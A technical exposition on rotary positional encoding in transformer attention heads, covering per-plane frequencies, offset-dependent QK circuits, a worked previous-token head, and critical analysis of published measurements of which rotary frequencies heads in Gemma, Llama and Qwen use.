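A real head has many planes. RoPE splits the $d_{\text{head}}$ coordinates of the query and key into pairs, and each pair is a rotary plane with its own frequency. In a 128-dimensional head there are 64 planes, with frequencies

$$\theta_m = b^{-2(m-1)/d_{\text{head}}}, \qquad m = 1, \dots, d_{\text{head}}/2$$

The base $b$ is usually 10,000, but Llama 3 uses 500,000. The first plane always turns by one radian per token, and each later plane turns more slowly than the one before by a constant factor. The table gives the number of tokens a plane needs for one full turn in a 128-dimensional head.

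| Plane | Full turn, base 10,000 | Full turn, base 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 tokens | 6.3 tokens |
| 17 | 63 | 167 |
| 33 | 628 | 4,443 |
| 49 | 6,283 | 118,000 |
| 64 | 54,400 | 2.56 million |

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, attribute Llama 3's larger base to the length of the texts it handles. Over its context of about 128,000 tokens, even the slowest-rotating plane would make more than two full turns at base 10,000, compared with about a twentieth of a turn at base 500,000.

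An analyst also has to know which coordinates form a pair. The formulas in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pair neighbouring coordinates, such as the first and second. *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (2026) pairs coordinate $m$ with coordinate $m + d_{\text{head}}/2$. The code that Barbero and colleagues publish does the same, so in a 128-dimensional head it pairs the first coordinate with the 65th. The conventions differ only in the order of the coordinates and work equally well for training a model. But applying the wrong one to a trained model's weights mixes coordinates from different pairs, making the results meaningless.

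The dot product of two long vectors is the sum of the dot products of their pairs, so the full score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_{m} A_m \cos(\theta_m \Delta + \varphi_m)$$

The amplitude $A_m$ is the product of the lengths of the query and key in plane $m$, and the phase $\varphi_m$ is the query's angle minus the key's angle in that plane. Both come from the residual stream at the two positions, before any rotation, so the offset appears only in $\theta_m\Delta$.

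RoPE also makes the planes meaningful in a way that single key coordinates in GPT-2 were not. With RoPE, a change of coordinates in the queries and keys must preserve the scores at every offset. Because the frequencies all differ, the only changes that do this rotate or scale each plane separately. The axes within a plane are still arbitrary, but the plane itself is a fixed part of the head, so an analyst can measure how much it contributes to a score.

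### A QK circuit for each offset

Write $R_\Delta$ for the matrix that turns every plane $m$ by $\theta_m\Delta$. In terms of the residual stream, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top\, W_{QK}^{(\Delta)}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad W_{QK}^{(\Delta)} = W_Q^\top\, R_\Delta^\top\, W_K$$

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses this form for models such as Gemma 2, with one matrix per offset. At offset zero the rotation disappears, leaving $W_Q^\top W_K$, which Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) assumes a fixed QK matrix in its theorems and likewise equates it with the offset-zero matrix under RoPE.

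With rotary encoding, Elhage and colleagues' table of scores for token pairs in a one-layer model becomes a stack of tables, one for each offset between query and key. The plain product, which leaves out the rotation, gives the table for offset zero, where the query and key come from the same position. This is an odd case to single out, because two different tokens never occupy the same position, so the model uses only the diagonal of that table.

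The stack is less unwieldy than it sounds. Let $W_{Q,m}$ and $W_{K,m}$ be the two rows of the query and key matrices that belong to plane $m$. Then

$$W_{QK}^{(\Delta)} = \sum_m \Big[ \cos(\theta_m\Delta)\, C_m + \sin(\theta_m\Delta)\, S_m \Big]$$

$$C_m = W_{Q,m}^\top W_{K,m}, \qquad S_m = W_{Q,m}^\top \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} W_{K,m}$$

A 128-dimensional head has 64 cosine matrices $C_m$ and 64 sine matrices $S_m$, each of rank at most 2, which together give the circuit at any offset $\Delta$. The plain product is the sum of the $C_m$ and leaves out every $S_m$. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) describes the same split in complex numbers, where the plain product is the real part and the imaginary part contains the information about direction. The sine terms depend on direction because they change sign when $\Delta$ does, while the cosine terms are the same for a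 token three places before the query and one three places after it.

Omitting the rotation can seriously misrepresent a head. Suppose a head has one plane that rotates by 1 radian per token, with its phase set so that the score is highest at offset $r$. The score at offset $\Delta$ is then $A\cos(\Delta - r)$, but the plain product, which omits the rotation, is $A\cos(r)$ at every offset. For a head that attends one token back, the plain product is $0.54A$, which suggests a mild attraction to every token. For a head that attends three tokens back, it is $-0.99A$, which suggests that the head avoids every token.

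The plain product is much more accurate for slow planes. At base 500,000, the slowest plane turns by only 0.0025 radians over 1,000 tokens, so its cosine stays near one, its sine near zero, and its contribution near $C_m$. The RoPE experiment in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* is consistent with this. It used some features whose effect on the score depends on position and some whose effect does not, and the singular vectors aligned with the position-independent features as well as they did without RoPE. Before relying on the plain product, an analyst should check how much of the head's score comes from planes that turn appreciably over the offsets in question.

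*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* also shows how to keep a fixed matrix. The method moves the rotation onto the inputs, replacing $x_i$ on the query side with

$$\tilde{x}_i = W_Q^{+}\, R_i\, W_Q\, x_i$$

where $W_Q^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which maps a query back to the residual stream. It treats the key side in the same way, with $W_K$ in place of $W_Q$. The plain product applied to the new inputs gives the correct score, provided the query and key matrices have full rank. The price is that the inputs now depend on absolute position and on the head, so the same token has a different vector at every place in the text. In a grouped model, the vectors on the key side are at least the same for the whole group.

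Some of what an analyst knows from $W_K$ holds at every offset. If the key matrix discards a direction $u$, then $W_{QK}^{(\Delta)}u = 0$ for all $\Delta$, because the rotation comes after the key matrix. The limits that a shared key matrix places on a group therefore stand. Scores for K-composition, which measure how strongly an earlier head feeds a later head's keys, do need care. For an induction head, the term that matches the current token with the token before $j$ becomes

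$$x_i^\top\, W_{QK}^{(i-j)}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, x_{j-1}$$

An induction head may match a query to a key hundreds of tokens away. A composition score computed from the product of the weight matrices without rotation measures their connection at offset zero, so it can overstate a match that rotation would eliminate at the distances where the head operates.

### The OV circuit

RoPE does not rotate values, so the OV circuit is still the single matrix $W_O W_V$. When a head attends to a token, what it writes depends on the residual stream at that token, not on how far away the token is. *RoVE* (2026) makes this explicit for a one-layer model, where routing information between positions remains separate from transforming it. Elhage and colleagues' argument about frozen attention patterns therefore still applies, and a RoPE model without MLPs is linear in its input tokens once the patterns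 are fixed.

*RoVE* proposes to rotate the values as well. The effective OV circuit at offset $\Delta$ would then have a rotation between $W_O$ and $W_V$, so a head could write different things for the same token at different distances. An analyst would have to study a family of matrices, one per offset, for both the QK and OV circuits.

### Content and position multiply

In GPT-2 the stream starts as a token embedding plus a position vector. If we replace the token X at position $j$ with the token Y, the first-layer score from position $i$ changes, before scaling and ignoring normalisation, by

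$$(e_i + p_i)^\top\, W_{QK}\, (e_Y - e_X)$$

The attended position $j$ does not appear in this expression, so for a given query, a head that scores Y above X at one position does so by the same margin at every other position. Under RoPE, the change is $e_i^\top W_{QK}^{(\Delta)}(e_Y - e_X)$, which depends on the attended token's position.

Changing the offset can reverse a head's preference between two tokens. Suppose one plane rotates by 1 radian per token, and the query has length 1 and angle 0. The keys of tokens X and Y both have length 1, with angles 1 and 3, so at offset $\Delta$ X scores $\cos(\Delta - 1)$ and Y scores $\cos(\Delta - 3)$. One token back, X scores 1 and Y scores −0.42. Three tokens back, the two scores are swapped.

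*LLM Biases* (2026) examines the converse case, in which two tokens have identical keys but are at different distances from the query. Their scores generally differ, and which is higher depends on the phases in all the planes, not on distance alone. A nearer copy of a token can therefore score below a more distant one.

The four-term split that Song and Zhong used on GPT-2 has no counterpart inside a rotary plane, because no term there depends on position alone. The cosine that contains the offset is always multiplied by an amplitude that depends on content. Gibson's positional kernel, the pattern a head would have if all tokens were identical, still exists for any particular token, but its shape and peak can vary with the token.

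The effects of content and position on the score can be approximately separated in two situations. If every token has nearly the same query and key in the planes that matter, the amplitudes and phases are nearly constant and the score depends almost only on the offset, which makes the head positional. If the planes that matter turn very little over the length of the text, the cosine depends almost only on the phase, so the score follows content and the head is content-based. The formula also allows heads that lie between these cases or use different planes for position and content.

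### A worked previous-token head

A previous-token head is the simplest positional head, and one plane is nearly enough to build it. Let every token have the same query and the same key, with the key's angle one radian ahead of the query's. The phase is then −1, and with a frequency of 1 the score is

$$s(\Delta) = A\cos(\Delta - 1)$$

The score is highest at offset 1, as intended. But at offset 7 the rotation has gone 6 radians further, which is close to a full turn (6.28 radians), so the query and key arrows nearly line up again and the score is $A\cos(6) = 0.96A$.

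A second plane can separate the two offsets. Suppose half the amplitude moves to a plane with frequency 0.562, which is the fifth plane of a 128-dimensional head at base 10,000. Its phase is −0.562, so that it also peaks at offset 1. The score becomes

$$s(\Delta) = \tfrac{A}{2}\cos(\Delta - 1) + \tfrac{A}{2}\cos\big(0.562\,(\Delta - 1)\big)$$

At offset 7 the angle in the second cosine is 6 × 0.562 = 3.37 radians, a little over half a turn. The cosine is therefore −0.97, and the two terms almost cancel. The table shows the scores as a fraction of $A$. It also shows the attention weights when the query can attend to itself and the seven positions before it, and $A$ is 10 after scaling.

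| Offset | One plane, score | One plane, attention | Two planes, score | Two planes, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.540 | 0.006 | 0.693 | 0.043 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.591 | 1.000 | 0.915 |
| 2 | 0.540 | 0.006 | 0.693 | 0.043 |
| 3 | −0.416 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| 4 | −0.990 | 0.000 | −0.553 | 0.000 |
| 5 | −0.654 | 0.000 | −0.641 | 0.000 |
| 6 | 0.284 | 0.000 | −0.331 | 0.000 |
| 7 | 0.960 | 0.397 | −0.006 | 0.000 |

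With one plane, the head gives 40% of its attention to a token seven places back. The second plane removes that error, but it rotates more slowly and so distinguishes neighbouring offsets less sharply, leaving offsets 0 and 2 with about 4% each. A larger amplitude fixes this smaller error but not the one-plane head's error at seven places back. At $A = 20$, the two-plane head puts 99.6% of its attention on the previous token, while the one-plane head reaches only 69%.

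In longer contexts, some wrong offsets again score nearly as high as the right one. With two planes, offset 13 scores $0.87A$ and offset 45 scores $0.96A$, because a shift of 44 positions is close to a whole number of turns at both frequencies. Adding a third plane at frequency 0.316, and splitting the amplitude equally among the three, lowers these scores to $0.31A$ and $0.72A$. Each added frequency makes it rarer for all the planes to realign at a wrong offset.

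In a grouped model, this construction lets heads that share keys attend to different offsets. If the whole group has one constant key, a head whose query is one radian behind that key attends one token back, and a head whose query is two radians behind attends two tokens back.

### Previous-token heads in trained models

Cheng and colleagues found much the same mechanism in Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Using 500 long texts cut to 6,000 tokens, they looked for heads that give, on average, at least 10% of their attention to one fixed offset. They found such heads in all three models at offsets below 5. In these heads, the queries and keys before rotation hardly vary between tokens. For each model, the queries, the keys or both had, on average, more than 90% of their squared length along a single direction. The lengths also varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 12% of the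 mean. On random tokens, most of these heads kept more than half of their average attention to the same offset.

The report that "at least one" of the queries and keys is nearly constant does not establish that amplitudes and phases are constant. If the keys are constant but the queries vary, the attended tokens do not influence the attention pattern, but the current token can still shift its peak. Changing the current token would reveal this dependence, but changing only the attended tokens would not.

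The weight matrices alone do not explain the constancy, because they have much higher rank than the queries and keys they produce. In the first layer of Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, Cheng and colleagues trace it to the token embeddings, which share a large common component that the head's matrices pick out. In Qwen2.5-7B, they attribute it to the constant bias vectors that the model adds to queries and keys. (They write that the measured biases are smaller than the rest, which contradicts this explanation and seems to be a slip.) An analyst who leaves the biases out of a Qwen2.5 head may therefore miss the part that makes it positional.

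The theory of Cheng and colleagues requires the sum $\sum_m \cos(\theta_m x)$ to be close to a constant at all distances $x$ up to the length of the text, except at $x = 0$, where it spikes. Shifting the phases then moves the spike to the desired offset. The two-plane head above meets this condition badly and the three-plane head somewhat better. Cheng and colleagues plotted the sum for the frequencies that contribute most in each of the three models and saw the expected shape. They prove that the condition is sufficient for such heads to emerge when a small two-layer model trains on a regression task, but they do not prove it for full-size models. The ripples in the worked example also appear in practice. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* reports that in RoPE models the previous-token heads peak one token back and oscillate periodically at other distances.

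Barbero and colleagues give scores for one previous-token head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. They compare each score with the product of the query and key lengths, which is the maximum possible score, reached when every plane lines up perfectly. For seven consecutive tokens, the scores for the previous token range from 13.7 to 35.3, which is 18% to 45% of the maximum. They regard this as support for their construction, in which the alignment is exact. The match is loose, and a head in the same layer that attends to the current token mostly reaches between 70% and 81% of the maximum. But the softmax depends on differences between scores. In the previous-token head, the previous token scores at least 10.6 higher than the current one, which makes its weight at least about 40,000 times as large, so a head can select almost perfectly between two offsets even when most of its planes are out of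 line.

### What one rotary head can and cannot do

With RoPE, attention scores shrink as tokens get further apart when the query and key point in the same direction in every plane. All the cosines then start at 1 and drift out of step as the offset grows. RoPE is usually justified by the claim that scores shrink with distance, but the supporting argument only bounds the size of the score by a quantity that tends to fall with distance, so a particular score need not fall. Barbero and colleagues object that real queries and keys need not start out aligned, and that the score of a misaligned pair can rise with distance.

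They prove first that RoPE allows a maximum at any offset. Given a non-zero query $q$ and a distance $r$, choose the key $k = R_r\, q$ and use it at every position. The score at offset $\Delta$ is then, before scaling,

$$\sum_m |q_m|^2 \cos\big(\theta_m(\Delta - r)\big)$$

where $q_m$ is the part of the query in plane $m$. All the cosines equal 1 at $\Delta = r$. They cannot all equal 1 at any other offset, because that would require a whole number of steps to make an exact number of full turns, which is impossible for these frequencies since $\pi$ is transcendental. The previous-token head above is the case $r = 1$. The result guarantees that offset $r$ scores highest but not by how much, as offset 7 showed.

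Their second result is that if the entries of the query and key are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected score is zero at every distance. This alone would not rule out decay, since scores could shrink in size while keeping a mean of zero. But the proof implies more than the proposition states. A rotated normal vector has the same distribution as the original, so the whole distribution of scores, including its spread, is the same at every distance. Barbero and colleagues also simulated both cases and saw decay for constant, aligned vectors and none for random ones. This shows that RoPE does not impose decay, but because trained queries and keys are not random, it leaves open whether a given trained head has learned it.

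The next two results compare RoPE with no position encoding (NoPE). Barbero and colleagues say that a head can learn a previous-token pattern if, for texts up to some fixed length and any $\epsilon > 0$, it can put more than $1 - \epsilon$ of its attention on the previous token. A NoPE head cannot learn this pattern. For example, in a text with a start token followed by the same word twice, the second and third tokens have identical keys. They therefore get identical scores from the third position, and neither can receive more than half of the attention.

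This proof assumes that the two copies of the word enter the head with the same residual stream, as they do in the first layer. In later layers, the two streams may differ because of what earlier layers wrote to them. Barbero and colleagues state that the result applies to a single head in isolation, and that several layers together can recover position from the causal mask. The proof therefore does not rule out previous-token heads in the NoPE layers of models such as Muse Spark Open, where RoPE layers also supply positional information.

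A RoPE head can learn the pattern by the construction already given. With $k = R_1 q$ at every position, the previous token scores strictly higher than all others, and lengthening the query and key widens every gap in proportion, so the attention weight approaches 1. The fixed maximum length matters because the required amplitude $A$ grows rapidly with text length in a single plane, the case for which Barbero and colleagues write out the proof. To give the previous token 99 times the weight of its closest rival, $A$ must be about 115 if the text is long enough to include offset 7, about 29,000 for offset 45, and about 2.5 billion for offset 711, since 710 radians is almost exactly 113 turns. The theorem is true for one plane, but a head of realistic size must combine several planes to use it over long texts.

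Finally, Barbero and colleagues prove a limitation of RoPE. If a head has only two dimensions, and so a single rotation frequency, it cannot reliably attend to a particular token at every position once the text is long enough. As the offset between query and key grows, the rotation comes arbitrarily close to every angle. Some offset therefore turns a positive score for the target negative, and another turns a negative score for some other token positive. If the text is rearranged to put the tokens at those offsets, the target no longer has the highest score and gets at most half of the attention. A NoPE head avoids this problem because its score for a given pair of tokens is the same at any distance.

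The proof does not cover real heads, which have 64 or 128 planes. Barbero and colleagues consider the two-dimensional case informative because some heads in Gemma 7B concentrate a content match in a narrow band of frequencies. "Long enough" can also mean longer than any text the model will see. The score of a perfectly aligned match falls to zero after a quarter of a turn. In the slowest plane of a 128-dimensional head, that takes about 13,600 tokens at base 10,000 and about 640,000 at base 500,000.

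One head in Gemma 7B attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token, which acts as an attention sink. Barbero and colleagues report the head's queries and keys in plane 119 of 128, which turns by about 0.0002 radians per token. Before any rotation, this plane adds 24.9 to the start token's unscaled score for an ordinary query, and −85.5 to the scores of other tokens. Over Gemma's context of about 8,000 tokens, the plane turns by 1.64 radians (roughly a quarter of a turn). Applying the cosine formula to the reported vectors shows that the start token's contribution stays positive over that whole range and is about 21 at the end. It becomes negative only at about 11,300 tokens, a distance about 40% longer than the model's context.

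Barbero and colleagues conclude that fast planes suit positional attention and slow planes suit content, and they see the same split in Gemma 7B's queries and keys. The theorem also suggests a remedy. If some planes are left unrotated, as in several recent models, a content match in those planes holds at any distance.

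## Measuring which rotary frequencies a head uses

Under RoPE, a head's score is a sum of cosine terms, one for each rotary plane. The lengths of the query and key in a plane determine how large its term can be. Finding the frequencies at which a head's queries and keys are long therefore gives a first idea of whether the head attends by position or by content. This takes only a few lines of code, but it measures how much each plane could affect the score, not how much it does. Long vectors in the slow planes also have more than one possible cause.

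### Query and key lengths by frequency

Barbero and colleagues measure frequency use in four steps:

1. Run the model on some text and record the queries and keys of every head.
2. Split each vector into its rotary planes, pairing coordinates as the model's code does.
3. Compute the length of each two-dimensional piece and average over the $N$ tokens:

$$\bar q_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |q_{i,m}|, \qquad \bar k_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |k_{i,m}|$$

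4. Plot the averages against frequency and compare heads and layers.

Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so the analyst can record the vectors before or after rotation. In a grouped model, the heads in a group share one KV head and therefore one key profile, so they can differ only in their query profiles.

Barbero and colleagues applied this to Gemma 7B, which has 16 heads per layer and 128 planes per head, using ten Shakespeare quotations. In every layer, most of the length, averaged over heads, was in the slow planes, though the first and last layers also had some in the fast planes. The value vectors, which RoPE does not rotate, showed no such pattern. Barbero and colleagues conclude that RoPE causes the pattern and that training shrinks the coordinates that turn too fast to be useful. Ten quotations are a small sample, but the query profile hardly changed when they used Italian,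 Chinese, Python code or sums of large numbers instead.

Layer averages hide differences between heads. In Gemma's first layer, two of the 16 heads have unusually high length in the fast planes, especially in the keys. Head 5 is a diagonal head, in which every token attends to itself, and Head 8 is a previous-token head. Barbero and colleagues report that fast-plane length was a consistent way to find positional heads, but they do not count how many it misses. A list by Cheng and colleagues suggests that it mainly finds the sharpest ones, which concentrate their attention on one offset. The list names 11 heads in the same layer that give at least 10% of their attention, on average, to the current or the previous token. It includes heads 4 and 7, which are almost certainly Barbero and colleagues' Heads 5 and 8, since Cheng and colleagues count from zero. These two give 100% and 90% of their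 attention to a single offset.

Llama 3.1 8B shows a similar preference for slow planes. The long pieces begin at a frequency of about 0.0006 radians per token in Gemma and at $500{,}000^{-40/64}$, or about 0.0003, in Llama (Barbero and colleagues say roughly 0.0001). These frequencies are close, but about a fifth of Gemma's planes turn at or below them, compared with three-eighths of Llama's. Barbero and colleagues take this to mean that Llama's larger base gives it more planes that turn slowly enough to be useful.

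They also plotted the queries of four heads in one group in Llama's last layer. One of them, a diagonal head, has much more length in the fast planes than the other three. All four heads use the same keys, so a plot of the keys alone would not have shown this difference.

### From lengths to contributions

Plane $m$ adds $c_m = |q_m|\,|k_m|\cos(\theta_m\Delta + \varphi_m)$ to the unscaled score. The cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the size of the contribution is at most $|q_m|\,|k_m|$. The contribution can be close to this bound, close to zero or strongly negative.

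Averaging the queries and keys separately loses more information. A plane with query length 10 and key length 0.1 can contribute at most 1 to the query-key dot product, while a plane with length 3 in both can contribute up to 9. Yet the first plane looks more prominent in a plot of the queries.

Even a large contribution may have no effect on attention, because adding the same amount to every attended token's score does not change the softmax output. Suppose a slow plane adds 20 to the score of each of three tokens, while a fast plane adds 3 to one token's score and −2 to the other two. The scores are 23, 18 and 18, and the first token gets 98.7% of the attention. Without the slow plane, the scores would be 3, −2 and −2, and the attention would be the same.

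A better measure is each plane's contribution $c_m$ to the query-key dot product. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compute it in *On the token distance modeling ability of higher RoPE attention dimension* by multiplying the rotated query and key coordinate by coordinate and adding the two products that belong to each plane. To see which planes shape the attention pattern, the analyst then holds the query fixed and measures how much each $c_m$ varies over the attended tokens. Cheng and colleagues did this for a query at position 100 in several heads of Qwen2.5-7B.

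### The apostrophe head

Gemma 7B's apostrophe head shows how much length and contribution can differ. The head attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe (from the "m" in "I'm", for example) and otherwise to the start token, so it must distinguish both what a token is and whether it is one place back. Its keys have visible length in the fast planes and a distinct band at the slow end, in plane 119 of 128.

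Barbero and colleagues report total scores of about 7 for an apostrophe one place back, about 2 for the start token, and between roughly 0 and −12 for all other tokens. The gap of 5 gives the apostrophe about 150 times the start token's attention weight. When no apostrophe is one place back, the start token has the highest score.

For ordinary tokens, the query in plane 119 is about (−4.1, 11.3), with length 12.0. The keys give the following contributions before rotation:

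| Attended token | Key in plane 119 | Key length | Largest possible contribution | Actual contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary token | (11.2, −3.5) | 11.7 | 141 | −85.5 |
| Start token | (−2.5, 1.3) | 2.8 | 34 | 24.9 |

This plane shifts the head's attention from ordinary tokens to the start token. The keys of ordinary tokens point away from the query, which lowers their scores, while the start token's key raises its score. An analyst who looked only at key length would conclude the opposite, because the keys of ordinary tokens are four times as long as the start token's.

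The head has 256 dimensions, so scaling divides these contributions by 16, to −5.3 for ordinary tokens and 1.6 for the start token. If the total scores that Barbero and colleagues report are scaled, as their size suggests, this plane supplies most of the start token's score. The plane also lowers ordinary tokens' scores at long range. With the reported vectors, the cosine formula gives these tokens a contribution between −85 and −141 before scaling at every distance in Gemma's context.

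The evidence for how the head finds apostrophes is less complete. Barbero and colleagues say that all tokens except the start token have about the same key in plane 119. If this includes apostrophes, the plane lowers their scores by 5.3 too, and the other planes together must add about 12 to reach a total of 7. They attribute this to the fast planes, which fits the lengths and the attention pattern, since slow planes could not separate a token one place back from a token two places back. But the paper reports the actual contribution only for plane 119, so the claim about the fast planes still depends on lengths.

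### Attention sinks and unusually large values

Barbero and colleagues suggest that heads use the slow bands to match queries and keys by the tokens' meaning. In the apostrophe head, the slow band only distinguishes the start token from all other tokens. Slow planes work as well for this distinction as for matching content. Long queries and keys in a slow plane may therefore mean that a head matches tokens by meaning, or only that it has an attention sink.

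If a slow plane adds nearly the same amount to every token's attention score except the first token's, it serves the attention sink. If its contribution varies among ordinary tokens, it may be matching content. The length profile cannot show this difference because it averages over all tokens, and the start token is only one of them. Barbero and colleagues publish the vectors for only one such head, so it remains unclear how much of the slow-plane length in Gemma serves attention sinks.

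Work on unusually large query and key values raises a related difficulty. Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, compute the size $M_{h,d}$ of each coordinate $d$ in head $h$, as the square root of its summed squares over all tokens. They call a value massive if

$$M_{h,d} > 5 \cdot \frac{1}{d_{\text{head}}} \sum_{d'} M_{h,d'}$$

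Jin and colleagues found massive values in query and key vectors but not in value vectors, and at similar coordinates in different heads. Their example, Llama 2 7B, has separate keys for every head, so this agreement is not just an effect of sharing. GPT-2 and OPT, which do not use RoPE, lack the pattern, so they attribute it to RoPE and see it as similar to the findings on Gemma. Their criterion applies to single coordinates, though, and the choice of axes within a rotary plane is arbitrary. The length of a query's or key's component in the whole plane does not depend on that choice.

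To find out what the large values do, Jin and colleagues replaced the largest entry in each query and key with an average value while the model read the prompt. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the change:

| Model | Maths problems (GSM8K) | Film reviews, positive or negative (IMDB) | Facts about cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.3 → 15.1 | 94.7 → 1.8 | 99.7 → 76.4 |
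| Llama 3 8B | 76.9 → 4.0 | 95.4 → 11.0 | 99.4 → 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.6 → 16.1 | 96.8 → 6.5 | 97.7 → 81.5 |

Accuracy at finding a passkey hidden in meaningless text also fell, from 100% to between 0% and 9%. Jin and colleagues conclude that the large values matter more for understanding the context than for recalling facts learned in training.

The damage is real, but this interpretation is doubtful. Guessing whether a film review is positive or negative would score about 50%, so scores of 2% and 11% suggest that the models mostly failed to give a usable answer. Llama 3 8B's outputs on this task also became highly repetitive. Performance on tasks with short factual answers may simply hold up better in a general breakdown. As a control, Jin and colleagues replaced the smallest entries and saw almost no change. Small entries add little to any attention score, so this control doesn't show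 that the large values have a special function beyond being large. If many heads depend on slow planes for their sinks, replacing the largest entries would also disturb the sinks, and the experiment does not distinguish this from a loss of content matching.

### Heads that attend at a fixed offset

The fixed-offset heads that Cheng and colleagues found in Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B give more direct evidence about the fast planes. The researchers call these heads "slash-dominant" because each one produces a diagonal line in a plot of its attention. They left out the first four positions when averaging a head's attention to an offset, because sinks there would have dominated the results.

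One measure of how much a head's queries and keys vary is the number of directions needed to capture 95% of their squared length. For the previous-token head in Gemma's first layer, the queries and keys each need two directions, compared with 180 for the residual stream that the head reads. For a previous-token head in layer 14 of Llama 3, the queries need one direction and the keys need 23, though a single direction captures 79% of the keys' squared length.

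To see which frequencies matter, they divided the 64 planes of a 128-dimensional head into a fast, a medium and a slow band. They then left six planes in one band unrotated and remeasured attention to the usual offset. The table shows examples. "L14H26" means layer 14, head 26, both counted from zero. The last column shows results for prompts of 6,000 random tokens with no planes changed.

| Head | Offset | Unchanged | Six fast planes unrotated | Six medium | Six slow | Random tokens |
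|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma L0H4 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.884 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gemma L0H7 | 1 | 0.904 | 0.043 | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Gemma L19H13 | 1 | 0.364 | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.741 |
| Llama 3 L14H26 | 1 | 0.516 | 0.077 | 0.509 | 0.515 | 0.701 |
| Qwen2.5 L13H13 | 1 | 0.664 | 0.108 | 0.629 | 0.654 | 0.904 |
| Qwen2.5 L6H15 | 4 | 0.114 | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.114 | 0.049 |

The fast planes have a large effect on most previous-token heads. Gemma's diagonal head, L0H4, is affected much less, probably because it has a larger score margin. Barbero and colleagues report scores for what seems to be the same head, in which the current token mostly leads the previous one by 35 or more. In the previous-token head, the previous token leads by only 11 to 30.

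Cheng and colleagues conclude that the fast planes matter most for these heads, the medium planes somewhat and the slow planes least. But the test shows only that these heads don't need the slow planes' rotation, not that they could do without the planes themselves. The fastest plane in Llama 3's slow band turns by about 0.0002 radians per token, or about one radian over the whole 6,000-token text. Over a few tokens, leaving it unrotated changes almost nothing, however much the plane contributes. Setting a plane's coordinates to zero would test whether the heads need the plane.

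In two Gemma heads, attention falls by the same amount whichever of the three bands is changed, from 0.364 to 0.282 in L19H13 and from 0.333 to 0.274 in another head. Three sets of planes are unlikely to matter equally to three decimal places, so the modified runs may have differed from the original in some other way. The large drops in L0H7 and in the Llama and Qwen heads do not have this problem, since they occur only when the fast planes are changed.

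The random tokens test whether a head's preference for an offset depends on ordinary language. A head could attend one token back because related words tend to be neighbours, and random text removes that reason. In many of the heads, the preference becomes stronger in random text. Cheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the pattern is built into the model. It also suggests that some of these heads are only partly positional. L19H13 gives 36% of its attention to the previous token in real text and 74% in random text, so something in real text probably makes it attend to other tokens. Only heads such as L0H4, which attends to the current token in both cases, look fully positional on this test. In random text, Qwen's L6H15 loses more than half of its already weak preference.

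Queries alone can set the offset a head attends to. In the first layer of Qwen2.5-7B, for example, heads 5 and 6 share a KV head, whose keys lie almost entirely along one direction. Head 6 gives 66% of its attention to the previous token, while head 5 gives 19% to the token two places back and 16% to the one three places back.

Cheng and colleagues also found much weaker preferences for offsets between 500 and 5,000 in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. For these, they lowered the threshold from 10% to 0.1% of attention, which is five times what each token would get if 5,000 tokens shared attention equally. One head in Llama's first layer, L0H29, passes this threshold at dozens of offsets between 563 and 3,574. A sum of cosines can produce such a pattern without a separate mechanism for each distance, because the planes come close to realigning at many offsets. Cheng and colleagues skipped offsets from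 5 to 499 because related words at those distances would make the effect of position hard to isolate.

### Two meanings of "positional"

Hong and colleagues also identify "Positional Heads", but these are long-range heads tied to the slow planes. In their paper, higher-numbered planes rotate more slowly, so the "higher dimensions" in the title are the lower frequencies.

They first computed each plane's contribution in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and versions of both that other researchers had adapted to longer texts. In most heads, the slow planes contributed most. For each pair of tokens, they then computed a "dominant dimension", an average of the plane numbers weighted by contribution:

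$$D = \sum_m m\, \frac{e^{c_m}}{\sum_{m'} e^{c_{m'}}}$$

Their Positional Heads are the heads in which $D$ correlates most strongly with the distance between the tokens. They calculated the correlation using the 100 tokens that each token attended to most.

The average can be misleading. If planes 1 and 64 contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, $D$ is about 32, even though the head does not use plane 32. The exponential also gives almost no weight to negative contributions. For ordinary tokens in the apostrophe head, plane 119 would have almost no effect on $D$, although it lowers their scores more than enough to stop the head from attending to them.

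Removing these heads shows that at least some of them matter for long texts. Hong and colleagues set the output of the top 10% to zero and compared this with removing a random 10%. The effect was clear with Self-Extend, a method for running a model on texts longer than it was trained on. On one question-answering task with inputs above 8,000 tokens, the score was 40.2 with all heads, 31.7 without the random heads and 5.5 without the top heads. Results with another method, CLEX, were mixed. Its scores on the same task were 28.0, 29.6 and 24.3, in the same order, but on a second task it scored higher without the top heads than with them.

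Hong and colleagues appear to conflict with Barbero and colleagues largely because the two groups define "positional" differently. Barbero and colleagues call a head positional if it attends to a fixed offset whatever the tokens are. Hong and colleagues call a head positional if it relies on different planes at different distances, and such a head may well attend to tokens because of what they are. A previous-token head can be positional by the first definition but not the second, because it attends at only one distance. Both groups find that most heads favour slow planes, though they use different measures on different models.

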